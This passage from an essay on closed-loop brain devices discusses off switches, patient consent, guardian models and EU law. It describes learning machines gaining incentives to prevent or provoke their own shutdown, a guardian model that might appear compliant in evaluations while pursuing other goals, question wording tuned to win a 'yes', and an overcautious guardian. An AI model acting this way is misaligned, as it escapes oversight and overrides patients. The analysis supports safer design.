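| Ask, and she answers wrongly 5% of the time | 5.5 | 9.4 |

When the machine is 60% sure, it should ask Irene, even though she sometimes makes mistakes. Once it is 99% sure, her mistakes would do more harm than its own, so it does better by ignoring her.

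That might be tolerable if the 99% confidence were justified, but a machine with a bad model of Irene can be just as confident. Ryan Carey (2018) constructed cases in which errors in a machine's assumptions about people's values removed its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued for designs in which shutdown relies on a weaker assumption, such as that one small, verified component works correctly.

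Anyone who agrees with Mill that choosing is valuable in itself will object to a system overriding a patient's choice, even if its confidence about what the patient prefers is justified. Assistance games also usually assume that a person's preferences stay fixed, so they don't by themselves remove the system's incentive to influence those preferences.

### Asking before acting

Engineers can require the machine to ask the patient, however confident it is. Chen and colleagues imagine a person with severe motor impairments who wants to change something in their surroundings. The agent asks what they have in mind, and they approve or reject its suggestions with a "yes" or "no" decoded from brain activity, so they don't have to spell out commands.

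An unnecessary question does less harm than a wrong action, but a noisy decoder could prompt far too many questions. The decoder that flagged 260 of 1,000 exoskeleton moves would prompt 260 questions if the exoskeleton asked after every flag. If it instead asked only when the first three tries of a new kind of move were all flagged, a bad kind of move would prompt a question 51% of the time (0.8³) and a good kind 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If 10% of the kinds of move are bad, about 88% of the questions would concern a real problem.

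This assumes that the flags are independent, which they won't be if a useful move startles the patient every time. The exoskeleton would then ask her about a move she wants. But she could say that she wants it, and the exoskeleton would learn something it couldn't have learned from any number of further recordings.

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose legal duties for AI systems that interpret brain activity, and suggest a similar pause for decisions about sharing brain data. If the system detects confusion or pressure, it stops to explain or ask questions, then goes ahead once the user shows genuine understanding. But the system has to judge whether she understands. If Irene gives the same answer three times and the device still doesn't proceed, it has taken the decision away from her. A limit on the number of pauses, after which her answer stands, would prevent this.

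Questions can also steer people. A machine that learns from the answers could learn which wording gets a "yes", and someone like Thomas, who was content with whichever treatment his doctor recommended, would be easy to lead. Designers can at least set the wording in advance and keep the machine from changing it.

### Advice, dials and off switches

A device can also leave the action to the patient. The epilepsy implant that Rita Leggett and Hannah Galvin tried only warned of seizures, and they decided what to do. A depression device could show Irene that her score is falling and let her choose whether to start the current. This prevents the device from intervening without her knowledge, but the information itself can do harm, as it did to Galvin. A severely depressed patient may also lack the energy to respond to a warning.

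Patients who adjust the current themselves have more control, but some will use it badly, as the woman with the thalamic electrode did. A reasonable compromise is for clinicians to set a safe maximum and let the patient choose freely below it.

An off switch is valuable because patients may have reasons to refuse stimulation that no score includes. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) mentions a patient with essential tremor, which causes shaking, who chose not to activate a stimulator because replacing its battery would mean frequent operations. A machine rewarded for reducing tremor would have scored that choice as a failure.

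But people rarely switch off something they don't notice. In some of the trials that Haag and colleagues reviewed, patients didn't notice the device working, while in others they could tell whether it was on. Irene's stimulator would need a display or log of its changes, and she would need to check it.

The switch can also distort what a learning machine does. If the machine adds up positive scores, it gets none while it is off, so its objective favours anything that makes Irene less likely to press the switch. The range described earlier creates the opposite problem. Its highest possible reward is 0, so if time spent off also counts as 0, a machine that can't get her into the range would score higher by provoking her to switch it off. Designers could remove both incentives by crediting the machine, when it is switched off, with the reward it predicted for staying on. They should in any case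 put the switch in a circuit that the learning software can't alter.

Stopping the current suddenly could bring back Irene's depression, so she needs a second switch that stops the learning and returns the device to the last fixed setting she approved.

### Comparing the score with the patient's account

An off switch helps only if somebody notices that something is wrong, and nobody did after Irene stopped rating her mood. The clinic could compare the score with her own view each week. At a calm time, before anyone told her the score, she would rate her week and say whether she was content with the treatment.

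A single disagreement means little because both numbers are noisy. If the weekly gap between them varies randomly by about 2 points, the average gap still varies by about 1 point after four weeks and 0.5 after 16, so the clinic would need about 16 weeks to detect a one-point drift with reasonable confidence. Daily ratings would reveal the drift sooner, but Irene found them a chore and gave them up.

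Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a similar check for a robotic arm that uses brain activity the user isn't aware of. The system would regularly test whether this activity still matches what the user consciously intends. If it didn't, the system would recalibrate and give priority to the conscious signals. That makes sense for reaching, where the user knows what they meant to grasp. In rehabilitation, the timing of the check would matter, because Ruth answers differently during the eleventh repetition than she does on Sunday.

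The comparison fails if the machine has changed Irene's standards along with her score. She may sincerely report an 8 when the device shows an 8, leaving no gap. To detect this, her doctor would need a record from before the change, such as a page she wrote about what she wanted from treatment. Asking her both with the current on and with it off would also help if the effects wear off quickly.

### What a low disagreement rate means

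Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how often people object. Their explicit disagreement rate is

(number of explicit disagreements ÷ number of interactions) × 100%.

They interpret a high rate as a sign that users are monitoring the machine and thinking critically about what it does. A high rate could equally mean that the machine works poorly.

A low disagreement rate is harder to interpret. Let q be the share of the machine's actions that a patient would reject on reflection, and d the chance that she objects to one of these actions. If she never objects by mistake, the disagreement rate is q × d. A rate of 2% could mean that the machine gets 2% of its actions wrong and she objects every time, or that it gets 40% wrong and she objects one time in 20, because she is tired, can't signal easily, trusts the machine too much or has given up.

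Designers could tell the two apart by measuring d. With the patient's agreement, the machine would occasionally propose something she has already refused. A 2% disagreement rate would be reassuring if she rejected 19 of 20 such proposals, but alarming if she rejected only one. Twenty proposals give only a rough estimate, and patients may object more readily to absurd suggestions than to subtly bad ones.

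However else designers use the objection rate, they shouldn't reward the machine for lowering it, because the machine could do so by making objections more tiring. Chen and colleagues discuss the worry that constant checking turns users "into supervisors rather than beneficiaries". They reply that the agent can state how confident it is and ask about unclear cases. This saves effort only if the agent's confidence is accurate.

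### Duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality

All these safeguards depend on the company building them in and keeping them. The law requires a fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, to act for another person's benefit because the fiduciary holds power over that person's affairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the same duties to apply to brain foundation models, large AI models that learn general patterns from many people's brain recordings and then adapt to particular users and tasks.

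Their main reason is that users can't check how a machine interprets their signals. Someone who types the wrong letter sees it on the screen, but if an implant misreads a signal, the user sees only what the machine does next and can't tell whether it made a mistake or steered them. The machine may act within milliseconds, and may use brain activity the user never intended to produce.

They propose three duties:

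- Loyalty means putting the user's welfare before profit or anyone else's interests, and disclosing whatever might interfere with this.
- Care means designing, testing and monitoring the system competently, and supporting the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- Confidentiality means exposing as little revealing brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent.

Loyalty would forbid a manufacturer from tuning Irene's device to keep her paying for a subscription, but it wouldn't settle whether a mood of 6 or 8 was better for her. A hedonist and a desire theorist could both be loyal to Irene and still choose different targets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define a user's best interest without restricting their autonomy, and suggest designs that let users overrule the system.

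To enforce the duties, they would divide the work between two models. A base model decodes the signals and proposes an action. A guardian model checks each proposal against written rules, and blocks or redirects those that break them. With the robotic arm, the base model may detect activity that precedes a conscious decision to reach. The guardian would let the arm use this activity to respond better once the person decides, but not to start moving beforehand.

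That rule is clear because the arm has a decision to wait for. Moods usually change without a decision, so it is less clear what a guardian for Irene's stimulator should block. An overcautious guardian could also refuse something she has deliberately chosen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' answer is soft paternalism, so the guardian could warn her but not stop her.

### Who checks the guardian?

The guardian is also a learning system, so it can fail in the ways other learning systems do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest training it partly on feedback from doctors, lawyers and ethicists, who would judge its decisions in simulated cases. They warn that it might learn to look compliant during these evaluations but pursue other goals once in use. Their paper proposes a design and does not test how well a guardian would work.

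Adding a second guardian helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each guardian misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same actions, they still miss 10% together. This is a serious risk for a mood device, because a guardian that relies on the base model's decoder shares the decoder's errors. If the decoder registers Irene's apathy as calm, the base model and the guardian will both treat her as calm.

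A guardian that checks one action at a time can also miss a slow change. It might approve each small adjustment that took Irene from 6 to 8. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore also want continuous monitoring for drift. In their example, sensors age and a model may fill in missing signals so freely that it invents data.

They don't expect software to be enough, because its developers set the limits and can change them under financial pressure. They would add independent review boards, standard tests, enforceable legal duties and changes to how companies are run, such as giving brain data to a separate trust that owes its duties to users. A review board could be an effective check on Irene's device, but only if it saw evidence the device didn't produce, such as her own reports and the history of her settings, and could order the manufacturer to stop.

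Lavazza (2018) argues in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* that neural prostheses should themselves detect and stop any unauthorised reading or alteration of brain activity. This would help against hackers, but it wouldn't help Irene much, because she authorised the device and the problem was how it operated under that authorisation.

### What the law governs

The widest-ranging standard is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) lists among its aims promoting wellbeing and protecting people's control over their own minds and bodies. These two aims would conflict if a machine raised Irene's mood against her wishes. As Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains, the Recommendation isn't legally binding, so it can guide but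 not dictate a manufacturer's choice of objective.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The ban on manipulation has three conditions, which Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, sets out:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
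2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Brain stimulation can bypass perception altogether, so it doesn't fit the usual idea of a subliminal message. Elizalde Carranza still thinks the ban can cover it, and notes that the Act's preamble mentions brain interfaces. The ban doesn't cover a device that only reads brain activity.

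The ban probably wouldn't cover Irene's case either. The current works below her awareness, but she feels well, so significant harm would be hard to show. Under the Act's preamble, the ban also "should not affect lawful practices in the context of medical treatment". This exception is sensible, since many good treatments work without the patient perceiving how. But the ban therefore protects patients least when a doctor and a manufacturer sincerely believe they are helping.

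The ban on emotion recognition is narrower still. The text, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, covers workplaces and educational institutions and exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons. A clinic could therefore use a headset to infer whether its patients were unhappy, though an employer generally couldn't do the same with staff.

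The AI Act's stricter requirements for "high-risk" AI, including rules on risk management and human oversight, will cover many medical devices but aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act, and COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives the new starting date for AI built into medical devices as 2 August 2028. Human oversight might help a clinician notice that Irene's target had moved, but it doesn't determine what the target should be.

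Medical-device approval comes closer. In the European Union and the United States, a manufacturer states what a device is for and must provide evidence that it is safe and works for that purpose. A company that sells a stimulator for depression needs evidence about depression, and couldn't simply market it as a way to make healthy people happier. But the company chooses the purpose, and the usual evidence for depression is a rating scale, which can miss changes such as apathy.

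Updates are a particular problem for devices that learn. American regulators can approve planned software changes in advance, so that each change doesn't need a new review. The update that let Irene's device set its own target would be poorly suited to advance approval, because it changed who made a decision about her treatment.

Neural-data laws mostly deal with a different danger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite California, which classes neural data as sensitive personal information, and Chile, whose constitution protects mental integrity. California's rules can limit who collects and shares Irene's recordings, but they don't govern what a company optimises with recordings it holds lawfully. Chile's principle is broader, but a court would have to decide whether a treatment the patient accepted had violated it.

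Elizalde Carranza concludes that the AI Act may already reduce many of the risks of neurotechnology, so new "neurorights" may be unnecessary. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, argue, in effect, that European law neglects how machines interpret brain data. For example, a pattern linked to frustration might mean that a patient needs help, wants to change tasks or is in physical discomfort. They also warn of "cognitive paternalism", in which a system puts short-term comfort ahead of therapy that requires struggle.

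Both could be right about different machines. The Act is well suited to a game that secretly manipulates its players, but not to an exoskeleton that makes Ruth's exercises too easy even though everyone involved means well. None of these rules directly governs which number a medical device should maximise. The model law that Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose would go further by requiring companies to monitor whether AI that interprets brain data serves the consumer's welfare, though a regulator or court would still have to decide what that welfare was.

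### What closed-loop trials report

Few researchers have examined these issues, although they could do so before any law required it. Haag and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices and found a dedicated ethics assessment in only one. Most mentions of ethics were formal statements, such as that a review board had approved the work. Five studies looked at how patients decided to take part. No study explicitly discussed self-determination or cognitive liberty, meaning control over one's own mental processes, or evaluated effects on patients' identity.

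The studies also collected little evidence on whether better readings meant that patients' lives had improved. All of them measured whether the device worked, but only 15 assessed quality of life after treatment, and nine compared it before and after on a standard scale. Those that used standard scales all reported significant improvements. This is encouraging, though researchers may be more likely to report quality of life when it has improved. Many studies also didn't describe how their algorithms adjusted the stimulation, so readers couldn't work out what the device was designed to achieve.

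Researchers who don't mention ethical issues in a clinical paper may still have discussed them with patients or written about them in a separate publication. In one study, discussions about the device and its alternatives went on for ten months before surgery.

The review also includes little about mood devices. Most of the 66 studies concerned epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or tremor, where patients and doctors usually agree on what the device should reduce. Only one included people with depression, and those 15 patients received feedback from a brain scanner, not stimulation. The 66 studies do not include the 2021 trial by Scangos and colleagues.
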